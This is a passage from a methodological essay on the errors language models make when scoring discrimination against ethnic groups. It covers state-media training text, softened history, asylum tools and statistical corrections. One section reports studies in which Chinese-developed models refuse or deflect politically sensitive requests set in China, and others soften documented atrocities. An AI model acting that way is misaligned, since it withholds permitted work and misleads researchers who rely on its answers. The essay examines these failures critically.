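| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Tibetan | 4.4% | 97.9% |
| French | 0.8% | 13.2% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The percentages for Uyghur and Belarusian leave a large remainder because some outlets have no label.

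Uyghur has the highest share of state media of any language in the dataset, at 17.8 per cent, but this is only about 30,000 of 166,000 pages. These pages may not all come from Chinese outlets, because the dataset's list also includes Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster whose Uyghur service has reported extensively on repression in Xinjiang. A high share of state media can include opposing accounts, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether state media would raise or lower a score.

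The 0.2 per cent for Chinese looks far too low beside the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found, probably mainly because WorldStateMedia identifies articles by web address, while Waight's team also found copies on other sites. Only 12 per cent of their matches came from known government or news sites, and 12 per cent of 1.64 is about 0.2. This close agreement is partly luck, because the two teams used different collections. Still, the shares in the table are likely to understate how far official text has spread.

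Among English web pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The rise since 2024 happened mostly because independent publishers began to block web crawlers. State media as a whole still fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of English pages. It makes up a tiny part of a model's English training text, although its share of the text about a particular dispute can be much larger.

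### Two accounts of the Crimean Tatars

The Crimean Tatars are a mostly Muslim people indigenous to Crimea. The Soviet government deported them to Central Asia in 1944, and many returned from the late 1980s onward. Russia took control of Crimea in 2014 and later banned the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body. Russia and Ukraine publish opposing accounts of the ban.

Politically controlled Russian outlets present the Mejlis as an extremist organisation. They report that Russia barred two of its leaders, Refat Chubarov and Mustafa Dzhemilev, for five years over statements that stirred up ethnic discord. They also quote Natalia Poklonskaya, then Crimea's prosecutor, as saying that the Mejlis existed to incite the population and commit sabotage. In this account, the state was acting against an organisation for security reasons, not persecuting a people.

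Controlled Ukrainian outlets present the Mejlis as the legitimate representative of an indigenous people under occupation. They report Russian persecution and cite rulings by United Nations bodies and the International Court of Justice. In their coverage, Akhtem Chiygoz, the deputy chairman of the Mejlis, accuses Russia of state terrorism against the indigenous population. On this account, a severity score should count the ban as part of the discrimination.

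The balance between the two accounts depends on the language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* used language models to extract factual statements from 269,001 Russian and Ukrainian articles. In English, 79 per cent of the statements about the Mejlis came from the Russian side, which had published about 50 times as many English articles as the Ukrainian side. In Russian and Ukrainian together, 68 per cent came from the Ukrainian side. A model prompted in Russian would presumably still draw more on the Russian account, and one prompted in Ukrainian on the Ukrainian account.

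How much the dispute affects a severity score depends on the period the model considers. The deportation of an entire people points to a 4 or a 5 for past treatment, whatever happened after 2014. For the group's present position, the Russian account might support a 2 and the Ukrainian one a 4 or a 5. The prompt also has to name a country of residence, and either "Russia" or "Ukraine" implies an answer to the territorial dispute. Because of the rule that restricts a group's history to the named country, this choice could also change which events the model considers.

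#### What happens when a model reads one side's articles

The researchers tested models' answers about disputed territories, including Crimea, in several languages, but didn't ask how severely Russia treats Crimean Tatars. Four models answered 720 questions about 251 territories by choosing the country each one belongs to. Earlier work had found that such answers vary with the language of the question. In the new experiment, the models could first read state media articles on the subject.

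The researchers measured the difference between languages as

$$\Delta = \frac{A_{\text{controller}} - A_{\text{others}}}{A_{\text{others}}}$$

where $A_{\text{controller}}$ is how often answers in the language of the country that controls the territory agree with Wikipedia, and $A_{\text{others}}$ is the same for the other claimants' languages. If the two rates are 80 and 40 per cent, the difference is 100 per cent.

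The effect exceeded 100 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R when the models were given only English-language articles from the country associated with the question's language. For a question in Russian, these were Russia's articles for foreign readers. Articles in the country's own language had a smaller effect, perhaps because state media for foreigners is more one-sided or because English text influences the models more.

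When the models read articles from all the claimants, their answers became more consistent between languages. They did not become more accurate. In half of the 16 combinations of model and reading material, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia, and giving a model every side's articles lowered it most. Mixing rival accounts can therefore make a model give the same wrong answer in every language. (Wikipedia is itself a debatable standard for disputed territories.)

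This experiment shows that four models, including one of the severity models (GPT-4o mini), can change their answers when they read one government's account. It doesn't explain the severity models' errors, because those models did not read any documents before they judged severity.

### Softened accounts of documented events

A model can also describe a well-documented event so mildly that it seems less serious. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) measures this using 500 events from 45 countries and regions. It pairs a factual summary of each event with a distorted version that a government or movement had promoted. For the Holocaust, for example, the distorted version is the deniers' claim that there was no systematic extermination.

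Five models answered 5,500 prompts about these events, written in 11 formats, including textbook chapters, museum labels and social media posts. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual summary than to the distorted version. With neutral prompts, the share of answers that weren't ranged from 10.6 per cent for Grok-3-mini to 31.6 per cent for Mistral 7B. With prompts for the distorted version, it ranged from 80.7 to 96.9 per cent. The severity prompt doesn't call for either side's version, so the neutral results are more relevant.

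Many of the failed answers to neutral prompts left out or softened the worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Such answers made up 54.5 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's failures and 44.3 per cent of Mistral's, or roughly 6 and 14 per cent of all their answers. Grok's most common failure was to treat the distorted and accurate versions as equally valid. Few of the failed answers presented the distorted version as true.

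Softened accounts would make severity scores too low, which seems to conflict with the severity study, where most of the large errors were overestimates. But Ortu and colleagues told the judges to fail an answer only for understating the number of victims, not for overstating it. Their study therefore shows that models understate some events, but not whether they do so more often than they exaggerate.

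Failure rates also varied with the format of the question. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels and debates, and lowest for fact checks and structured data records. A severity score with a short explanation is closer to a data record, so models may soften history less in this task than in a commemorative speech.

#### Disputed histories with plenty of independent text

The results by country suggest that official distortion does less harm where others have written a lot about it. The models failed in 11.4 per cent of answers about Germany and 12.2 per cent of those about Russia and the Soviet Union, although Nazi and Stalinist propaganda is a large part of both sets. The failure rate was 17.8 per cent for China, 22.1 per cent for North Korea and 38.4 per cent for Guinea, which Ortu and colleagues included as an example of a poorly documented country.

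One proposed explanation is that the Holocaust and Stalin's purges have extensive records and broad international agreement, and that people who dispute distorted accounts add explicit corrections to the training text. For a country with little documentation, that text may include only the government's version and a few outside accounts.

Each of these five figures is based on at least 40 events, so they are much more reliable than Iran's 52.7 per cent, which comes from a single event. But the events differ between countries, and some are harder to summarise than others. No historians helped choose the events or write the summaries. Five graduate students checked 30 answers, and the judging models' majority verdict matched theirs in 86 per cent of cases. Only two of the ten countries in the severity study, the United States and Brazil, appear here, with three events between them.

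### Refusals and filtered text

China's rules for AI services require companies to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Accusations of discrimination against Uyghurs or Tibetans could easily count as such content. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' refusals reflect such political limits, using ten models from China, the United States and the wider open-weight community.

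Their most useful comparison set the same request in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. General caution can't explain this gap, because a cautious model would refuse the request wherever it was set. The gap also appeared in open-weight models, so researchers can't avoid it by running a Chinese model on their own computers.

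The models were most likely to refuse requests that could help people organise, even for a peaceful demonstration in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese censorship similarly found that censors often tolerate criticism but suppress posts that could lead to collective action. A severity score doesn't help anyone organise, which should make a refusal less likely. However, the models also refused some criticism unrelated to organising.

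In Chinese, models more often deflected, avoiding the request without openly declining it, instead of refusing outright. Deflection could distort a severity study more than refusal, because a researcher will notice a missing score but could mistake a 3 at the end of a vague answer for an ordinary rating. Liu, Yu and colleagues did not ask for severity scores, so it is unknown whether models would respond this way.

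Developers can also remove political material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde prepared text for a model in 34 European languages. Tilde blocked websites linked to propaganda but still found anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5 per cent of those documents.

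Filtering out propaganda by topic reduces the influence of Russian state media, which should raise the severity scores for groups whose treatment those outlets play down. But the filter may also remove evidence against the propaganda, such as Russian-language memoirs of the Crimean Tatar deportation, which would lower the scores.

### Palestine and Algeria in the severity study

Disputes over history do not seem to be the main cause of the country gaps. Governments, communities and scholars disagree about Palestine's past more openly than about almost any other country's, yet its correlation with the reference scores was 0.73, higher than Algeria's 0.52.

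The comparison is weak evidence against the idea, since Chatterjee and colleagues had only 14 answers from Palestine and 35 from Algeria. On Fisher's scale, the two correlations are 1.0 standard errors apart, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Palestine's correlation is also only 1.1 standard errors from Brazil's, the best of any country. The Palestinian sample is so small that its result is compatible with either serious harm from disputed text or no harm.

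A correlation could also miss the harm, because it barely changes when an account raises every group's score equally. Disputed text would lower the correlation mainly by changing the order of the groups, as the mistaken 4 for "White" may have done. Even a correct order doesn't show that the models were neutral, because the models and the student raters could have taken the same side. The models had probably learned from many of the sources that the raters consulted.

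The findings on Germany and the Soviet Union suggest another reason why models might do fairly well on Palestine. People have written an enormous amount about it from many positions, so no single government controls the text. WorldStateMedia contains about 62,000 pages from Palestinian state outlets and 10,000 from Israeli ones, which can only be a small fraction of what has been written about the conflict.

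Algeria looks at first like a better candidate for the influence of state media, because the government controls all of its state outlets in the dataset. An official history that emphasized French crimes and mostly left out discrimination against Berbers would raise the majority's score and lower the Berbers'. That would fit the 4s for "algérien" and "Arabo-musulman". It might also fit the 2s for "North African" and "Nord-africaine", if the raters had Berbers in mind.

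The small amount of text makes this unlikely to be a main cause. Algerian state outlets supplied 4,783 English pages and 97,600 pages in other languages. Even if all 97,600 were in Arabic, they would be less than 0.2 per cent of the collection's Arabic pages. Copies on other sites could increase the share, as they did in China, but a model can learn about French colonial rule from independent historians without any Algerian state media.

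Refusals don't explain the gap either, because the study produced a score for every combination of answer, prompt and model. None of its models came from a Chinese developer. Some scores near the middle could still be evasive, but the worst errors for Algeria were 4s, 2s and a 1.

Politically controlled text therefore probably explains little of the difference between Algeria and the other countries, at least with English prompts. Researchers could test this by scoring clearly described Arab and Berber groups in Algeria with the same prompt in English, French and Arabic. If official accounts matter, the Berbers' scores should fall relative to the Arabs' when the prompt is in Arabic. Scoring the same two groups in Morocco, where the government has its own official history, would help show whether the change came from Algerian accounts or from Arabic text in general.

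## What wrong scores do to research and decisions, and how to correct them

Scores that exaggerate discrimination can make its effects look smaller. Suppose a health researcher compares how often people from a mistreated minority and the majority fall ill. The majority has 800 people and a correct severity score of 1, and 80 of them (10 per cent) are ill. The minority has 200 people and a correct score of 4, and 50 of them (25 per cent) are ill. The true gap is 15 percentage points.

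A model now gives half of the majority a 4, perhaps because those 400 people typed a label such as "algérien". Level 4 then has 600 people, of whom 90 are ill (40 from the majority and all 50 from the minority), a rate of 15 per cent. Among the 400 people still at level 1, the rate is 10 per cent. The researcher measures a gap of 5 points and concludes that a history of discrimination matters only a third as much as it really does.

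A uniform error would have done far less damage. If the model had added one level to every score, the majority would have a 2 and the minority a 5, and the gap between them would still be 15 points. A uniform shift causes trouble mainly when a researcher uses a fixed cut-off, such as "4 or higher", or when groups at levels 4 and 5 both get a 5 because that is the top of the scale.

### How errors distort an estimate

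In the textbook case, errors are random and unrelated to the true score. The estimated effect of one extra level then shrinks to a fixed share of the true effect, which Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, give as

$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}$$

where $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_\eta^2$ the variance of the errors. In the invented country these are 1.44 and 2.16, so the formula predicts that 40 per cent of the effect will survive, or 6 points. The actual figure was 5, because the errors were not random: they only affected people whose true score was 1. A researcher who used the formula to undo the damage would get 12.5 points instead of 15.

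Errors can also inflate an effect. If the majority members who typed the misread label were also sicker than the rest, the measured gap would be larger than 5 points and could exceed 15. In simulations by Canen and Enamorado, uncorrected estimates were sometimes close to half the true value and sometimes well above it. They also reanalysed a study of more than half a million speeches in the German parliament, in which a text model had rated how typical of women each speech was. For most outcomes, correction increased the estimated effect of that rating by 50 to 100 per cent.

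Sometimes the severity score is the outcome, for example when a researcher compares the average severity of discrimination in former colonies with that in other countries. An average error of zero is no protection here, as a short derivation in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows. Let a model's scores be too high by $\delta/2$ in one half of the sample and too low by $\delta/2$ in the other. The estimated difference between the halves is then wrong by

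$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)} = \frac{\delta/4}{1/4} = \delta$$

where $Z$ is 1 for one half and 0 for the other, and $\varepsilon$ is the signed error. If former colonies get scores a quarter of a level too high and the other countries get scores a quarter too low, the comparison is off by half a level.

*Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025), a review of the statistics, argues that high accuracy doesn't prevent this either. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), Egami, Hinck and colleagues simulated a study whose labels were 90 per cent accurate. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time.

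#### Misclassified race in American voter files

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* provides the best recent evidence from real data. It compares guesses about voters' race with the race they reported when they registered. In Florida, the share of registered Democrats was 53.1 points higher among Black voters than among White voters. When Gemini 3.0 Flash inferred race from names and counties, the estimated gap was 38.9 points. With the usual American method, based on surnames and local population figures, it was 20.8 points.

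The model's classifications distorted smaller gaps more. They reduced the difference between Hispanic and White voters from a true 10.5 points to 0.8, and put Asian voters 1.5 points below White voters when they were actually 6.0 points above. Yet they reproduced the Black–White gap in frequent voting almost exactly (−6.4 points against a true −6.5). A researcher therefore can't determine how wrong a particular finding will be from a single accuracy figure for a set of scores.

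### Who could be harmed outside research

British asylum officials use a language model to learn how other countries treat their people. The interior ministry has a tool, Asylum Policy Search, that finds and summarises the ministry's own notes on conditions in asylum seekers' home countries. A second tool summarises asylum interviews. Both use GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), which dates their full introduction to July 2025 and April 2026.

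Neither tool scores severity, but a summary that leaves out a law against a minority could mislead a caseworker much as a low score would mislead a researcher. The person affected could then lose a valid claim to protection.

The pilots give some reassurance. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), users of the policy search got enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, and 79 per cent of survey respondents were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately. Sampled decisions were of about the same quality with and without it. But users' confidence is a weak measure of accuracy, and only 50 decision-makers tried this tool. Specialists also removed 9 per cent of the interview summaries from the other pilot because of errors or missing information.

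Sources disagree about how carefully staff check the output. Alsherif and Deen write that caseworkers don't have to verify it against the original source. According to the ministry's evaluation, users of the policy search need to open the full country document, and a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page adds that they must read all the evidence in a case. Both accounts could be true, since staff may have to read the evidence without having to compare it with the summary. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that ministry experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. Alsherif works for the group, which campaigns against the tools, so the two critical accounts are not independent.

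In October 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it had completed a pilot in which immigration officers practised interviewing refugees simulated by language models. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) cites this pilot as a reason to study how models portray foreigners. In the study's 500,000 short stories, written by five older models, characters from minoritised nationalities were more than fifty times as likely to have a subordinate role as a dominant one.

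That ratio should be read with caution because the example prompts ask for stories about, say, an American star student who mentors a struggling one, so a foreign character could usually only be the weaker one. Nguyen and colleagues generated 292,500 more stories in which the stronger character came from one of 195 countries, and report that the bias towards the United States persisted. But this check rests on few cases, since only 172 of these stories had a character from another country. The study shows how models write fiction. It is unknown whether officers trained on simulated refugees judge real ones differently.

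Wrong scores could do similar harm in teaching. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) examines classroom stories in which a student called Sarah was a high performer helping others in about half of her appearances, and the students she helped often came from minorities. A teacher who asks a model how badly a group was treated could likewise pass on a wrong answer to a whole class.

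Scores could also be used to allocate aid, since governments already rely on deprivation indices to decide where money goes. Suppose a fund in the invented country divides a fixed sum equally among everyone with a score of 4. If the scores are correct, 200 people share the money. The model's overestimates raise that number to 600, so each member of the minority the fund is meant to help gets a third of the intended amount.

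### Better rules and clearer questions

Explicit scoring rules are the only correction that researchers have tried on severity scores themselves. The rules produced more exact matches for two of the three models. Chatterjee and colleagues tested the six rules only together, however, so it is unclear which ones helped. Leaving out one rule at a time would take six more runs of 334 answers, or 2,004 scores per model. It might also show that a rule makes scores worse, which is plausible for the one that raises scores for mixed ancestry.

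Rules work best when the problem is a missing convention. If the 400 people in the opening example all wrote the name of their nationality, the rule on national labels would correct all their scores. It would not correct the scores of people who wrote "Arabo-musulman". The six rules also need a seventh that states whether to score a group's past treatment or its present position, and for which years.

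The rules may teach a model only the raters' conventions. To check, researchers could compare pairs of minorities in the same country that the rules treat alike but whose histories differ. If the model ranks these pairs more accurately with the rules, the rules are helping it apply what it knows. If the rules only move majority groups' scores down to 1, the model has learned only the conventions. That may be enough for a particular study, but the gain would disappear with raters who use other conventions.

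Errors about which group a label means need a separate step before scoring. The model could first list the groups a label might mean, and the survey could then ask the respondent to choose. "Indian" in the United States would no longer get a 5 when the respondent's family came from India. This adds one question to the survey, and it doesn't help when the model has the right group but applies the wrong period or threshold. If the survey is already over, the researcher can score each plausible meaning and run the analysis with each score.

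Comparing several models' labels could be a cheap way to find the ambiguous ones. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, three models assigned the same people to racial, religious or caste groups in eight settings. The models were generally more accurate in settings where they agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But agreement was higher than accuracy in six of the eight settings. In Florida, for example, pairs of models agreed on 86.4 per cent of voters, while their average accuracy was 75.2 per cent. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but models can also agree on a wrong one.

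### Giving the model sources to read

Retrieval supplies documents along with the question, so the model depends less on what it learned in training. This should help most where training text is scarce. For a Kabyle respondent in Algeria, a system might fetch a history of Berber politics, the country's language laws and a recent human rights report, then prompt the model for a score with references.

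The British policy search is a working example of retrieval from a closed collection. It searches only the ministry's own country documents, which keeps out propaganda and content farms but makes the output depend on what officials chose to write. Three quarters of the users surveyed wanted further development, such as more sources. An open web search lacks this restriction, so it risks bringing in unreliable sources such as state media.

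Models also weigh conflicting documents unevenly. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gave models contradictory information in different languages and measured which version they followed. The models tended to discount Russian text and favour Chinese text, and models from the East did so more strongly. There was also some evidence that models prefer the main language of the place they come from. A severity system that retrieves an English and an Arabic account of the same events might therefore favour one because of its language. Translating every document into a single language before scoring would be a simple precaution.

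Web search could also help check scores after the model produces them. In a trial in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, an agent based on Claude Code looked up 100 pairs of names to decide whether both referred to the same person, place or organisation. It was right in over 90% of the cases it decided. It reached no decision on about a third of the pairs, mostly obscure entities or names shared by several people or places. In a second trial, on the race of 108 local officials, it found four errors in the human labels.

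An agent like this could look for mistakes in both the students' reference scores and the models' scores. It would probably fail most often on little-known groups, where help is most needed. The reference scores have been public since 2025, so researchers would also have to keep the agent from finding them.

No amount of retrieval will settle whether the scale measures past treatment or present position.

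### Averaging several models

When models err in different directions, averaging their scores cancels part of the error, as it did for GPT-4o and Llama on democracy. Songhori averaged four models' scores for state and social power and treats the mean as the main result, reasoning that independent models rarely make the same idiosyncratic mistake. Songhori also warns that biases in shared training data could inflate every country's scores, and averaging would not remove those biases.

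How much averaging helps depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. If $k$ models each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and any two have an error correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]}{k}$$

Averaging several models' scores reduces error less when their errors are correlated, as they probably are in models trained on much the same web text. If four models are each typically off by 0.8 of a level and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 0.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 0.63, and adding more such models would never bring this below 0.57.

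Averaging scores across models may achieve little, as the opening example shows. If a second model also gives half of the majority a 4, and they are the same people, the average changes nothing. If the two models' choices are independent, 200 members of the majority average 4, 400 average 2.5 and 200 average 1. Then 70 of all 400 people at 4 are ill, or 17.5 per cent, so the gap between the top and the bottom is 7.5 percentage points, half of the true gap.

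*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends combining several prompts and models to reduce random error. Researchers then use a sample scored by experts to address the bias that remains.

### Scoring a random sample by hand

The most dependable correction accepts that the model makes mistakes and measures their effect on the final result. The researcher scores a random sample of respondents by hand, calculates the gap in that sample once with human scores and once with the model's, and adds the difference to the gap among everyone else. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, call this "Predict-Then-Debias". In simplified notation,

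$$\hat\theta = \hat\gamma_{\text{rest}} + (\hat\theta_{\text{sample}} - \hat\gamma_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\hat\gamma_{\text{rest}}$ is the gap according to the model's scores among people without human scores. Within the hand-scored sample, $\hat\theta_{\text{sample}}$ is the gap according to the human scores and $\hat\gamma_{\text{sample}}$ is the gap according to the model's scores.

In the invented country, the corrected gap is 5 + (15 − 5) = 15 points. A real sample would never match the population exactly. If it showed gaps of 18 and 7 points instead of 15 and 5, the estimate would be 5 + (18 − 7) = 16. Some of the sampling error cancels out because both gaps are measured on the same people.

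The method's estimates are right on average however bad the model is, but a bad model adds little precision. The table applies the method to a survey of 10,000 people from the invented country, 500 of them scored by hand. It also includes a much better model, which wrongly gives a 4 to only 5 per cent of the majority. The margins are approximate 95 per cent intervals.

| Scores used | Model wrong on 50% of the majority | Model wrong on 5% of the majority |
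|---|---|---|
| Model scores for all 10,000 people | 5.0 ± 1.3 | 12.5 ± 1.8 |
| 500 human scores alone | 15.0 ± 9.0 | 15.0 ± 9.0 |
| Both, combined with the formula | 15.0 ± 7.9 | 15.0 ± 3.8 |

An estimate based only on a model's scores looks precise but is wrong. Even the better model, which scores 96 per cent of the population correctly, gives an interval that ends at 14.3, just below the true gap. After correction, the better model's scores and the 500 human scores together give an estimate as precise as one from about 2,800 human scores alone. With the worse model, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 650 human scores.

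Kluger and colleagues also give a tuned version that puts less weight on poor model scores, so that in large samples the interval is no wider than with human scores alone. In one test, they regressed house prices on incomes, road density and night-time light, using satellite images to predict the last two for most places. The uncorrected estimate for light was consistently too high, and the corrected one was about right. As in the health example, the predicted quantity explains the outcome.

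#### When the severity score is the outcome

Egami and colleagues developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for studies in which the model's label is the outcome. It replaces each person's score with

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

where $\hat g_i$ is the predicted score, $Y_i$ the human score, $R_i$ is 1 if someone scored the case by hand and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability with which the researcher chose the case for hand scoring. In the full method, a second statistical model predicts the human scores from the language model's. In the simplest version, $\hat g_i$ is just the language model's score.

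Suppose ten people typed "algérien" and the model gave each a 4. The researcher chose one of them, with a probability of one in ten, scored that person by hand, and gave a 1. Nine people keep their 4, and the tenth gets 4 + 10 × (1 − 4), or −26. No person can have a severity score of −26, but the average over all ten is (36 − 26)/10 = 1, which is the correct score. The adjusted scores are only meant for averages and regressions, so a caseworker or aid official couldn't use them to judge an individual.

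The researcher must know every selection probability $\pi_i$, and none may be zero. Choosing only cases that look suspicious gives all the others a probability of zero. The researcher can still favour suspicious cases, as long as every other case has some chance of selection and the weights account for the difference. In a survey with many repeated answers, the researcher might score all the common labels by hand and a random tenth of the rare ones.

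#### How many cases to score, and what can still go wrong

In tests on 18 datasets, Egami and colleagues found low bias and reliable intervals. Very small samples make intervals less reliable. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with 25 human labels, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so at least 86 per cent of the time on every task. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* typically advises experts to score 5 to 10 per cent of the material. For the 334 answers in the severity study, that would be 17 to 33 answers, or two or three per country, far too few to correct country gaps. The number of human scores in each group being compared matters more than the percentage.

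*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out that these correction methods reduce false findings but don't explicitly control how often a study misses a real effect. With the table's margin of 7.9 points, most studies would fail to detect a real gap of 6 points.

A researcher can learn more from the same human work by keeping the model's probability for each level instead of only its top choice. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this decision can materially affect precision. Free software exists for both methods, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes worked code examples.

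The larger problem for severity scores is that the correction replaces the model's judgement with that of the people who scored the sample, including their choice of whether to score past treatment or present position. If their scores were inconsistent, this would leave errors that the formula can't correct. The sample must also come from the population under study, because errors measured in Brazil are little help in estimating those in Algeria.

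#### Corrections without human scores

Some methods avoid hand scoring by making assumptions about the errors. Canen and Enamorado split the material behind each score into two parts, have a model score each part, and use one score to correct for the noise in the other. This works when the errors in the two scores are unrelated. It suits long documents, but a one-word survey answer can't be split. And if a model misreads "algérien" every time, both scores contain the same mistake, which the method would treat as part of the true value.

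In the American voter files, a standard correction called BIRDiE raised the estimated Florida party gap from 20.8 points to 62.9, which overshot the true 53.1 but was much closer than before. But it also moved the Black–White gap in the share of voters living in richer neighbourhoods from −12.4 points to −40.0, when the true figure was −28.6. The method as applied there assumes that once race is known, a person's name and location carry no further information about the outcome. That assumption plainly fails for an outcome that measures where people live.

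### What a study should report

So that readers know what the scores mean, a study should state whether they cover past treatment or present position, which years they cover, and how it handled labels with more than one meaning. It should also publish the full prompt, the exact model version and the date of the run, since a later model may shift scores by a different amount. Committing to one model and prompt before looking at the health data would prevent a researcher from trying several and keeping the one with the most striking result.

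The most useful single table would compare model scores with human scores at each severity level, for each country. It would show whether each error was too high or too low, including errors of only one level. Each country's figures should have confidence intervals, and researchers should report how often the human raters agreed before they discussed their scores.

For the main finding, a study should report three estimates: one from the model's scores alone, one from the human sample alone and the corrected one. It should also give the sample's size and how it was drawn. A large difference between the model-only and corrected estimates suggests that the model's errors affected the result. The researchers should then repeat the analysis under the other reading of the scale, at least for countries where a formerly colonised people now governs. If the effect of discrimination on health appears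 under only one reading, readers need to know that before they use the result.
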